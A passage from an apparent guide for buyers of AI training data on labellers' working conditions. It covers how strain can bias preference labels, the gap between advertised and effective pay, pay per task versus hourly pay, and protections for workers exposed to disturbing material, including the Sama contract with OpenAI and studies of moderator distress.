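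Not telling labellers what they did wrong also harms the project. They can't correct wrong labels they don't know about, and people who see colleagues removed after admitting a problem learn to hide their own. A short notice that gives the reason and lists the items concerned, with a few days to appeal, would also help the project find faulty gold questions.

### Whether pressure harms the data

Tiredness and strain could damage preference data in two ways. A tired labeller who guesses adds random errors, which partly cancel out over many labels. Strain could also bias many labellers' judgements in the same direction, and collecting more labels from the same team would not correct that.

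Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an audit framework dated September 2026, set out the second possibility. Suppose strained people produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two answers. The overall preference for that answer moves by

0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

which takes it from 50% to 53%. In a reward model, the gap between the two answers' scores becomes ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Training can enlarge this. If the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting model is 0.1, a model that began by giving each answer half of the time ends up giving the comforting one 77% of the time.

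Checks on agreement could miss the shift, because the labels of people who work under the same conditions may all shift in the same way. Shared conditions also make a large sample less informative. In the framework's example, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels within a group. Their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent people.

All these inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured no labellers. They propose a hypothesis with five testable predictions. One is that labellers' preference for unconditional reassurance grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only vendors and developers hold the records needed to test this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and that direct evidence from preference comparisons is limited.

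There is also little evidence on how ordinary time pressure affects labels. Four of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees blamed fatigue for some errors. The accounts from Chris, the retail expert and Salomons suggest that pressure could spoil data by leading labellers to hide hours, use AI secretly and avoid difficult tasks. None of these sources compared labels made under pressure with labels made without it. The Skywork comparison comes closest, but it varied the information and tools labellers had, not how much pressure they were under.

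A buyer could run that test cheaply by giving 40 labellers the same 50 comparisons with settled answers, with half the labellers randomly assigned a tight target time and the rest given none. At seven minutes each, the 2,000 labels would cost at most about $4,700 at $20 an hour. If accuracy is normally about 80%, a fall of five points would probably show up. The buyer would have to pay for all the time worked and promise not to drop anyone for being slow, or the labellers with the tight target might switch off the clock while they work.

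## Setting pay

Labellers who work with the clock off also lower their own pay. An advertised rate applies only to the hours that a platform counts, while effective hourly pay takes in every hour the job took:

effective hourly pay = earnings / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose a labeller on $21 an hour has this week:

| | Hours | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on the clock | 20 | $420 |
| Unpaid training | 3 | $0 |
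| Waiting for tasks | 5 | $0 |
| Work with the timer off | 2 | $0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **$420** |

A labeller who is paid the advertised $21 an hour for 20 hours, but also has ten unpaid hours, earns $420 for 30 hours. That is $14 an hour, a third less than the advertised rate. The gap grows when work is scarce. If the tasks run out after eight paid hours and the unpaid hours stay the same, the labeller earns $168 for 18 hours, or $9.33 an hour.

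### What labellers earn

Published pay figures come from job advertisements, workers and vendors, and hardly any account for unpaid time. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from platforms' public job boards for 7 November to 4 December 2026. PYMNTS repeats rates that Bloomberg saw recruiters advertise in October 2026. Workers gave their own rates in a Communications Workers of America survey and to reporters for Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. AFP (2025) reports a pay promise by Scale AI. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government's development agency, repeats figures from earlier articles and studies.

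| Work and place | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, mostly general raters, 2025 | $15 (median) | Reported by workers (Communications Workers of America) |
| Mercor contractors on a project for Meta, 2025 | $21, then $16 | Reported by workers, with company emails (Business Insider) |
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents, 2026 | $90 (median) | Advertised (AITraining.jobs) |
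| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents, 2026 | $24 to $300, depending on the platform | Advertised (AITraining.jobs) |
| Software engineers, 2026 | Up to $120 | Advertised (PYMNTS) |
| Specialists in condensed matter physics, 2026 | $170 | Advertised (PYMNTS) |
| Civil rights attorneys, 2026 | Up to $400 | Advertised (PYMNTS) |
| All Mercor contractors, 2025 | $95 (average) | Given by the vendor (Business Insider) |
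| Scale AI's workers in each country, 2025 | At least the local minimum wage | Given by the vendor (AFP) |
| Informally employed workers in poorer countries | $1.50 to $2 in some cases | Second-hand (GIZ) |

Advertised rates vary widely between platforms. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller company. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of this gap probably reflects seniority, since the same category can include a surgeon and a bookkeeper. The rate card counts open roles rather than hours worked, so it does not show how many people earn these rates or for how long.

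A few rates are even higher. A February 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, quotes a Mercor contractor who didn't expect to ever earn as much again.

But a high hourly rate can produce a small income. Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid its roughly 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day. That is about $50 each, or roughly half an hour's work at the average rate of $95 an hour that its chief executive gave. Many of the contractors probably did no work on a given day.

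The figures for poorer countries are the least certain. GIZ takes the $2 rate from an article about Indian data workers and cites press reports that OpenAI's contractors in Kenya earned less than $2. It names Venezuela and Argentina as large sources of labellers but gives no rate for either.

Outsourced workers' pay can also depend heavily on bonuses. GIZ cites an investigation by the labour rights group Equidem, which found that bonuses made up 50% to 70% of some moderators' and labellers' pay and that workers lost them if they missed their targets. For someone who normally earns $2 an hour, 60% of it in bonuses, missing a month's targets would cut that month's pay to 80 cents an hour. Buyers should therefore ask vendors for the base rate and the bonus separately.

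### A union's survey and a vendor's survey

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks.

| Job status | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
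|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

The Communications Workers of America report a median of 29 paid hours a week. At the overall median wage of $15 an hour, this comes to $22,620 a year if the work continues for all 52 weeks. The wage figures are based on 137 answers, only 21 of them from contractors.

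Unpaid time was common:

- 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% got paid when no tasks were available.
- 53% got no pay for the tests that qualified them for a job.
- 26% got no pay for training. Among contractors, the figure was 56%.

A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited three unpaid hours a week would effectively earn $13.59 an hour. With eight hours of waiting, this would fall to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective pay, and 73% of those believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. People who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to calculate it, so the 73% probably overstates how common the problem is.

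Scale AI commissioned and paid for a much larger survey. The consultancy Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of American workers on Scale's platform Outlier and analysed 914 responses for *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (December 2025). It prepared the questions in consultation with Scale, and the report does not give a response rate.

Of the respondents, 94% said income had drawn them to the work, 93% cited the freedom to set their own hours, and 91% cited a schedule that fitted around other commitments. Most (87%) said they used the money for rising living costs or regular bills. About 64% thought the work offered good opportunities to progress.

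None of these questions measures whether people were satisfied with their pay or with the job as a whole. A parent may choose labelling because it fits around school hours and still think it pays badly. Oxford Economics report no question on overall satisfaction and no pay rates, though Outlier knows what it pays. The survey asked how many hours people worked, including onboarding and research, so one more question about weekly earnings would have given a rough estimate of effective hourly pay.

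The report also says 94% of respondents had other professional or academic activities. That figure includes full-time carers, retired people and the 16% who did only other freelance work and were looking for a job. Half of respondents had a regular job or ran a business outside the gig economy.

### How recruitment could bias the results

Suppose half of all labellers are unhappy with their pay. If unhappy people are three times as likely to see and answer a union's survey, they make up

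(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%

of the responses. If a vendor's survey has the opposite problem, because unhappy people have left or ignore its emails, they make up 25%. A bigger sample would not fix either result, so the vendor's 914 responses are not automatically better evidence than the union's 160.

The *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* probably over-represents people with complaints, because TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) told people before they began that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". The sample also leans towards Telus and GlobalLogic, whose raters work on Google products. These two companies employed more of the respondents than any others, and the union organises raters on those products. The $15 median may therefore describe pay at Google's contractors better than pay for American labellers in general.

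Scale's survey is probably biased in the opposite direction. Scale invited people with Outlier accounts, and anyone the platform had removed was less likely to receive an invitation. The union's questionnaire was open to anyone who had done such work in the previous six months. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a platform in a survey it paid for, even an anonymous one. Scale also had a stake in the results because, as Combs notes, the US labour department was considering a change that would make it easier for companies to use contract workers.

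The two surveys are probably biased in opposite directions, so the points on which they agree are the most reliable. Workers in both valued flexible hours, and many in both depended on the money for ordinary expenses. In the union's survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and some interviewees said they could not do a conventional job. Higher pay with fixed shifts could leave these workers worse off.

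The Aapti Institute, a research organisation, based GIZ's report on interviews with 38 experts and consultations on Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. It did not survey workers. It found the experts through its reading, its networks and other experts' recommendations. Those named include union leaders, labour researchers and a member of TechEquity, but nobody from a large data vendor.

Such a group is well placed to describe how bad practices work. For example, the report describes fixed-term contracts in Kenya that end just before workers qualify for regular benefits. But it can't show what share of workers have such contracts or what a typical labeller earns.

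### When the same work fell from $21 to $16

In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta, code-named Musen, was ending because of "project scope changes". More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to two of them. Soon afterwards, Mercor offered contractors places on a new project, Nova, which paid $16 an hour, 24% less than the $21 they had earned on Musen.

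A contractor who moved to Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. The contractor said people had wanted to boycott the project but could not afford to. Shortly before, managers had told them that Musen would run until the end of the year.

Mercor told the contractors by email that Nova would have steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours, and that the new rate would "offer greater earning stability". A Mercor spokesperson told Business Insider that the publication's information was inaccurate but would not say which details were wrong. The spokesperson added that the company always makes clear that projects are temporary.

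Steadier work could make up for a lower rate, but only if it greatly reduced unpaid time. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that Musen had recently paused at times and that some contractors had lost promised hours. In the example week at the start of this section, the labeller earned $420 from 20 paid and 10 unpaid hours. To earn the same at $16 an hour without working longer overall, the labeller would need 26.25 paid hours and would have to cut unpaid time from 10 hours to 3.75.

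Mercor's email did not promise steadier work. A higher limit on hours lets people work more when tasks are available, but does not guarantee any tasks. A buyer who is told that a lower rate comes with steadier work should ask the vendor to guarantee a minimum number of hours in writing.

### Whether higher pay improves the labels

There is little direct evidence on how pay affects quality, but one experiment suggests that clear instructions matter more than a bonus. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) reports an experiment in which 307 people labelled images for a base payment of £4.50. They were given clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard, and some people in each group could also earn a one-off £3 bonus for accuracy.

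| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear rules instead of a vague standard | 14% higher |
| Adding the £3 bonus | 3% higher |

People with both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%. They were also the slowest, taking 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than people with the vague standard and no bonus. Laux and colleagues conclude that rules were the cheaper way to raise accuracy, even allowing for the extra time.

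The experiment tested a one-off bonus on a task that takes seconds, while a rubric can take hours, so it does not show that low wages are harmless. Pay may matter more because it affects who applies and who stays. After a cut like Mercor's, people with better offers are the most likely to leave, and they may well be the best labellers. A vendor could test this by comparing labels from before and after a pay cut, both for the whole team and for the people who stayed.

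### Paying by the task or by the hour

Paying per task rewards speed. Suppose a platform pays $7 for a comparison that it expects to take 20 minutes, which comes to $21 an hour. A labeller who checks the facts and takes 30 minutes earns $14 an hour, while one who skims and takes 15 minutes earns $28. A buyer that can't detect the difference pays the careless labeller twice as much per hour as the careful one.

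Payment per task also makes labellers bear the cost of hard or faulty tasks. A former Outlier worker told the Communications Workers of America about a project that gave people two hours to make a model fail and paid them only if they succeeded. Suppose such a task pays $60 and always takes the full two hours. A labeller who succeeds 70% of the time earns an average of $21 an hour. If the model improves and the success rate drops to 40%, the labeller earns $12 an hour for the same work.

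Hourly pay avoids this, unless a strict time limit on each task brings the same problems back. A Telus worker described reviewing a video for ten minutes but getting paid for only the estimated five. For a rater on $14 an hour, that works out to $7 for each hour worked.

Payment per task suits short, uniform jobs that a buyer can check cheaply, provided the buyer bases the price on how long careful people take. Hourly pay is safer for long comparisons, rubrics and attempts to make a model fail. The buyer can control costs by reviewing unusually slow work instead of refusing to pay for it.

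### Paying for training

In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons, six hours of paid training for each of 25 labellers cost $3,000, or 9% of the labour bill. Each labeller also works about 52 paid hours on the project at $20 an hour, so if the vendor didn't pay for training, their effective pay would fall to about $17.90 an hour.

Labellers would lose much more if the project stopped early. After ten paid hours, each would have earned $200 for 16 hours of work, or $12.50 an hour. Unpaid training therefore lets a vendor recruit people cheaply before it knows whether it has enough work for them.

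Unpaid training is also easy to skip. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, a rater at the language services company WeLocalize said employers "suggest" training rather than require it, so that they don't have to pay for it. In the same survey, 87% of respondents said they sometimes received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Clear rules helped labellers in Laux and colleagues' experiment, but such rules are useful only if labellers have time to read them.

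Qualification tests are harder to pay for, because a popular project may have thousands of applicants. A vendor can keep the first test to a few minutes and pay a fixed sum for any longer trial.

### Guaranteeing hours

A vendor that doesn't pay labellers for waiting can recruit far more people than it needs at almost no cost. Workers at Mindrift, a platform that pays for each task completed accurately, told the Pulitzer Center that they had waited weeks or months after joining without getting any tasks. Meanwhile, the company celebrated reaching 10,000 members. A spokesperson said that the supply of tasks varies and that some people start only when new projects arrive.

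The size of the team changes effective pay even when the rate stays the same. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 hours of work a week at $21 an hour, and each labeller spends three unpaid hours a week waiting for it. A larger team lowers effective hourly pay, because each labeller gets fewer paid hours but waits just as long.

| Team | Paid hours each | Weekly earnings each | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
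| 50 labellers | 20 | $420 | $18.26 |
| 200 labellers | 5 | $105 | $13.13 |

The vendor's wage bill is $21,000 either way. People in the smaller team get more practice, and a reviewer has fewer people to supervise, which should help quality. The larger team can take on a sudden order more easily and may include a wider range of views.

A guarantee of minimum weekly hours makes the vendor pay labellers for some of the time they spend waiting for work. In the 10,000-comparison project, guaranteeing the 25 labellers ten hours each during a one-week pause would cost $5,000, half as much as paying for their usual hours. This is $2,000 more than training replacements would cost, but it keeps the team together.

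The vendor can offer a guarantee without fixed shifts by reserving ten hours of tasks for each person and letting them choose when to do them during the week.

### Choosing a rate across countries

A project that hires in several countries can follow each country's minimum wage, pay a local living wage, or offer one rate everywhere. A living wage is an estimate of what a worker must earn to cover a household's basic costs at local prices. GIZ recommends that AI companies and their vendors match living-wage benchmarks and pay for training.

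The table shows what each choice would cost for 1,300 hours of labelling, about as many hours as in the 10,000-comparison project. It uses an invented country with a minimum wage of $1.50 an hour and a living wage of $3.50. The last column assumes that a third of the labeller's time is unpaid.

| Rate | Hourly pay | Wages for the project | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local minimum wage | $1.50 | $1,950 | $1.00 |
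| Local living wage | $3.50 | $4,550 | $2.33 |
| One worldwide rate | $20.00 | $26,000 | $13.33 |

A vendor can truthfully say that its hourly rates match the local minimum wage even if a third of its labellers' working time is unpaid and they therefore earn a third less than that minimum. Scale's promise, as AFP reports it, is about hourly rates, so what labellers earn under it depends on how much of their working time Scale counts.

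Moving from the minimum to the living wage would cost this buyer $2,600 more in wages, only about 5% of the original project's $48,871 price. The higher wage might reduce turnover among trained labellers, but it would not give them a living income unless the project also paid for time spent waiting and training.

A single worldwide rate gives people equal pay for the same work and lets a project choose labellers for their knowledge and language rather than their price. It also removes the financial reason to hire in poorer countries, so some buyers would probably move the work to richer ones. Where the rate far exceeds local pay, many more people will apply than the project can take, so strict screening matters more. One rate makes most sense when a project needs people from particular places anyway, such as Swahili speakers to judge answers in Swahili. Comparing costs is not enough to decide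 whether paying less in poorer countries is exploitative.

### Working back from effective pay

Whatever rate a buyer chooses, it can start from the effective pay it wants labellers to receive:

advertised rate = target effective pay × total hours / paid hours

The buyer could bring effective pay up to $21 an hour in the example week by paying $31.50 for each of the 20 task hours or $21 for all 30 hours, at a cost of $630 either way. Paying for all 30 is better because the buyer saves $21 for every hour of waiting it eliminates. If the budget is fixed at $420, the buyer can pay $14 for every hour and advertise that rate. Fewer people may apply, but those who do will know what they will earn.

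## Protecting labellers from disturbing material

Some labellers are paid to read about child abuse or look at photographs of corpses. Higher pay may compensate them but doesn't prevent harm, so a buyer also has to decide who sees such material, for how long and with what support.

### Why people have to see harmful material

A program that detects hate speech learns from passages that someone has already marked as hateful. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) points out that an automatic filter therefore depends on people seeing the material first. *AURA* (2024), a study of how to support this workforce, groups content moderation and data labelling with red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the fault.

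Four kinds of task carry most of the risk:

- **Toxicity labels.** Labellers read passages and mark them as violent, hateful or sexually abusive.
- **Crime-scene images.** Kenyan labellers zoomed in on the wounds of dead people and outlined them, to train a system that writes autopsy reports, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News.
- **Sexual content.** Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day.
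- **Red-teaming.** In American lawsuits against Scale AI, workers say they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone.

Milder material can also cause distress. Das and colleagues cite a project in which labelling ordinary news articles gave people nightmares.

Red-teaming adds another risk because the labeller has to think and write like someone who means harm. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing this role can cause guilt that only reading disturbing material does not. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress, though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker when people interacted with the learner only through text, as most red-teamers do with chatbots.

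### OpenAI's contractors at Sama

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. OpenAI wanted the passages labelled to train a detector for toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reported the case for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

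OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, labelling text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, suicide or torture in detail. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Most labellers received a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 for the explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy.

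Sama disputes several of Perrigo's findings:

| | Perrigo's findings | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and only in groups for two of the four workers | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time |

A labeller with 250 passages to finish has just over two minutes for each, while one with 70 has nearly eight. The difference also affects counselling, because all four workers said they rarely attended due to pressure to be productive. Sama would not tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74. It said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

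OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI also said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them refuse any task without penalty.

In February 2022, Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

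Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Employees told Perrigo that managers gave them another reason for the cancellation: a TIME article that month about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeller said the team had told Sama that they relied on the work to support their families.

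In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all work on language data by March, ending a Facebook contract that about 200 people in Nairobi worked on. Former Facebook moderators are suing Sama and Meta. OpenAI has since told AFP that it has strict workplace safety rules for its subcontractors and acts when they break them.

### The Kenyan survey of December 2025

A more recent survey suggests that exposure is still common among Kenyan data workers. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 people through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective. None were paid for taking part. 120 of them labelled data and 67 moderated content, so at least 53 did both.

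| Exposure to graphic content | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Every day | 60 |
| Every other day | 25 |
| Sometimes | 4 |
| Never | 45 |

About half of respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. The most common gross salary was $200 to $300 a month, and 78% earned no more than $300. People who saw graphic content more often did not earn noticeably more, even among those with similar hours and experience.

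The survey can't show how common exposure is among all Kenyan data workers. People who join a workers' collective may have worse jobs than other data workers, and Wilson and colleagues do not report how many members saw the questionnaire. One of the researchers belongs to a Kenyan tech workers' organisation. The question on exposure also put hate speech and sexual abuse in one category, so the answers don't distinguish people who read insults every day from people who watched killings.

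Fifty-one respondents said they had worked directly for OpenAI, not through an outsourcing firm or platform. Some of them may have misunderstood the question, since developers usually hire such workers through intermediaries. The survey had no questions about health, so it provides no evidence of how exposure affected respondents.

### Diagnoses and self-reports

The largest set of clinical diagnoses comes from the lawsuit by Facebook's former moderators. The head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). The psychiatrist wrote in an affidavit that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource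 Centre, *PTSD, depression and anxiety*).

A psychiatrist's diagnosis is stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire. But these moderators were suing over their health, so the number does not show what share of all moderators become ill. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes another case of PTSD, in a moderator treated at a Barcelona hospital. This case supports the link between the work and the illness but does not show how common the illness is.

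Surveys are better suited to measuring how common distress is, though they rely on people's own accounts. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company and found moderate to severe distress in 24.4%. An earlier survey of anonymous volunteers recruited online found 34.6%. That figure may be higher because distressed people were more likely to volunteer, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and location.

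In Spence and DeMarco's study, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher for distress, on a scale from 0 to 40, than those who saw it less than monthly. This does not prove that exposure caused the distress, because the study asked about content that moderators themselves found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing. Half of those who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved since the move.

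There is less evidence about people who label data for AI, and most of it consists of personal accounts. Asia told Koebler that he had developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual problems, but he also had a second job sending sexual messages to strangers under false identities, so the harm can't be traced to labelling alone. Pendse and colleagues collect reports of nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers, but note that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Moderators' experience is a reasonable warning for labellers who see the same material all day, but a poor guide to the risk for someone who sees one unpleasant prompt a week.

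### Warning people and letting them refuse

A warning lets people turn down a job before they see the material. It should include realistic examples, because "sensitive content" could mean swearing or a beheading. The evidence that warnings help is weak. Zevo Health's *Impact of Content Moderation Work on Cognitive and Emotional Wellbeing*, a company blog post, reports that moderators felt better prepared when recruiters had shown them detailed examples. There seems to be no published experiment comparing labellers or moderators who received such a warning with those who did not.

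A vendor can warn its labellers only about material it knows to expect. If Sama's account of the image pilot is right, its staff learned about the illegal categories only after they had started work. A buyer should therefore describe the worst material it expects before the vendor recruits labellers, and ask for their consent again if the material changes.

Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop a task whenever they choose. Workers have sued the company, alleging that it lacked adequate safeguards. Nobody appears to have tested whether a right to refuse tasks protects labellers' health, and how much it helps depends on what they lose by refusing.

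At Sama, the bonus for explicit material made up 29% of a junior labeller's pay before commission ($70 of $240). A labeller who asked to move to ordinary work would have lost it, as most of the team did when the project ended. If the bonus were abolished, labellers would lose less pay by refusing explicit material, but those who did the harder work would get no extra pay. A vendor could instead keep paying the bonus for a month or two after a labeller transfers.

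Payment per task creates a similar problem. Suppose a task pays $7 on completion and takes 20 minutes. A labeller who stops after 15 minutes because a passage is too upsetting loses all $7, and so is tempted to finish. The vendor can avoid this by paying for the time already spent and offering another task at the same rate.

Labellers may also fear that they will be offered less work later if they refuse a task. There is no good public evidence on how often this happens, partly because platforms rarely explain why someone's work has stopped. Where people lose access to work without being told why, as some do on Data Annotation Tech, they can't assume that refusing has no consequences. A vendor can check by comparing the hours it offers people in the month after they refuse a task with the hours it offers similar people who did not refuse.

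### Limiting exposure

Spence and DeMarco's results give some support to limiting how often people see distressing content. Moderators who saw it weekly or monthly had almost the same distress scores as those who saw it less often, and only those who saw it daily had distinctly higher scores. Giving people several days between difficult batches may therefore help. But no trial has compared such a schedule with daily work, and no study supports a particular number of hours or items as safe.

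Breaks alone may not be enough. In *Awe versus Aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and some saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures did little to offset the strain, and people who had moderated for longer had a worse experience. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* reports that showing pleasant clips between disturbing videos did reduce negative emotions. These tests measured short-term mood, so they do not show whether breaks prevent lasting illness.

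A limit on exposure can also cut people's income. Someone allowed one hour of disturbing material a day needs other work at the same rate for the remaining hours. Otherwise, they have good reason to hide how much they have seen.

### Blurring, greyscale and softer wording

Das and colleagues had crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk each classify nine images as sexual, violent or safe, with six kinds of display. The last column below gives the share who agreed they would feel emotionally drained by such work.

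| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, a click uncovers an area for good | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, the mouse pointer uncovers an area briefly | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

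People were not significantly more or less accurate with the three adjustable displays than with unblurred images. Uncovering small areas with the pointer gave the best combination of accuracy and comfort, and the reduction in overall exhaustion was statistically significant. But the task took about 14 minutes and people were predicting how a whole job would feel, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of such work.

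Professional moderators may react differently. In Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Google's reviewers tried both greyscale and blurring on their normal work. According to Das and colleagues' summary, greyscale improved the reviewers' mood, but blurring irritated them. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) notes that both can hide details and strain the eyes. Neither suits a task such as outlining wounds, because the labeller needs to see the details that the filter hides.

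Text is harder to soften because the harm lies in its meaning. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people moderate 100 hateful comments. One group saw the originals, a second saw versions that hid who was under attack, a third saw milder wording, and a fourth saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group. Participants praised the changes in interviews, but the changes did not measurably improve their mood or reduce their fatigue.

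People who saw the altered comments also rated the hatred as less severe. That matters little if labellers only have to decide whether a comment breaks a rule. If they have to rate severity, the softened text would bias their ratings, so they should see the original before scoring it.

### Letting a model filter first

A model can now read much of the disturbing material in place of people, as one did in the German study of hate speech, but people still have to label the test data.

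Using a model to filter material reduces the total amount of disturbing content that people see, but can make each remaining hour of work worse. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 passages are disturbing, and a model labels 90% of those and 95% of the harmless ones without human help. People then read 200 disturbing passages and 400 harmless ones, so the disturbing share rises from 20% to 33%. If the vendor fills the time saved with passages from other clients, filtered in the same way, each labeller sees two thirds more disturbing text per day. No study cited here measured whether filtering by a model improves labellers' health.

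Models can also write some red-team attacks, but Pendse and colleagues argue that finding harms in unfamiliar settings still depends largely on people's own experience.

### Counselling during and after the contract

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but did not differ significantly from other moderators in general distress or wellbeing. The survey can't show whether the services helped or whether healthier people were more likely to use them. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, so a labeller should be able to see a therapist without a manager learning about it.

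*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which offered them resilience training during paid hours. Attendance was 80% to 90%. Over roughly a year, secondary trauma did not change significantly, while burnout rose by 1.16 points on a scale from 10 to 50.

Savio and colleagues see this stability as a sign that the programme may protect people. But they all work for TaskUs, and their study had no comparison group because they thought it unethical to withhold support. Only 131 people completed the last survey, and if those who struggled most had left, the average would make the workers look healthier than they were. As the researchers suggest, TaskUs could compare two programmes without denying anyone support.

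Labellers seem to need paid time for counselling. Sama's workers were entitled to counselling but said that pressure to be productive kept them from using it. A vendor can remove that conflict by lowering the day's target for anyone who attends a session.

No published study appears to have tested counselling for labellers after their contracts end. The Kenyan diagnoses suggest that some will still need it a year later, when freelancers have usually lost any support the vendor provided. The buyer can set aside money for this counselling before the project starts.

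### What protection might cost

Suppose a buyer wants toxicity labels for 10,000 passages, with three people reading each one for five minutes. The 30,000 readings take 2,500 hours and cost $50,000 at $20 an hour. Each extra label adds to the cost, as in any labelling project, but it also exposes another person to a potentially disturbing passage.

The buyer could instead have a model label all the passages and have people label 1,200 of them as a test set. Getting three labels per passage would take 3,600 readings, or 300 hours, and cost $6,000. Fifteen labellers limited to an hour a day would finish in 20 working days and could do ordinary tasks for the rest of their shifts.

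Each labeller could have four individual counselling sessions during the project and two afterwards. At $100 per session for the therapist and $20 for the labeller's time, the 90 sessions cost $10,800, more than the labelling does. The total is still $16,800, about a third of the original cost, and labellers do 88% fewer readings. The hourly limit and the number of sessions are guesses, so the buyer should ask labellers after the first week whether to change either.

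## Contracts, employment law and supplier audits

Paid training, counselling and the right to refuse upsetting tasks depend on a vendor's goodwill unless a law or contract requires them. Which laws apply depends first on whether the labeller is an employee or an independent contractor.

### What turns on employment status

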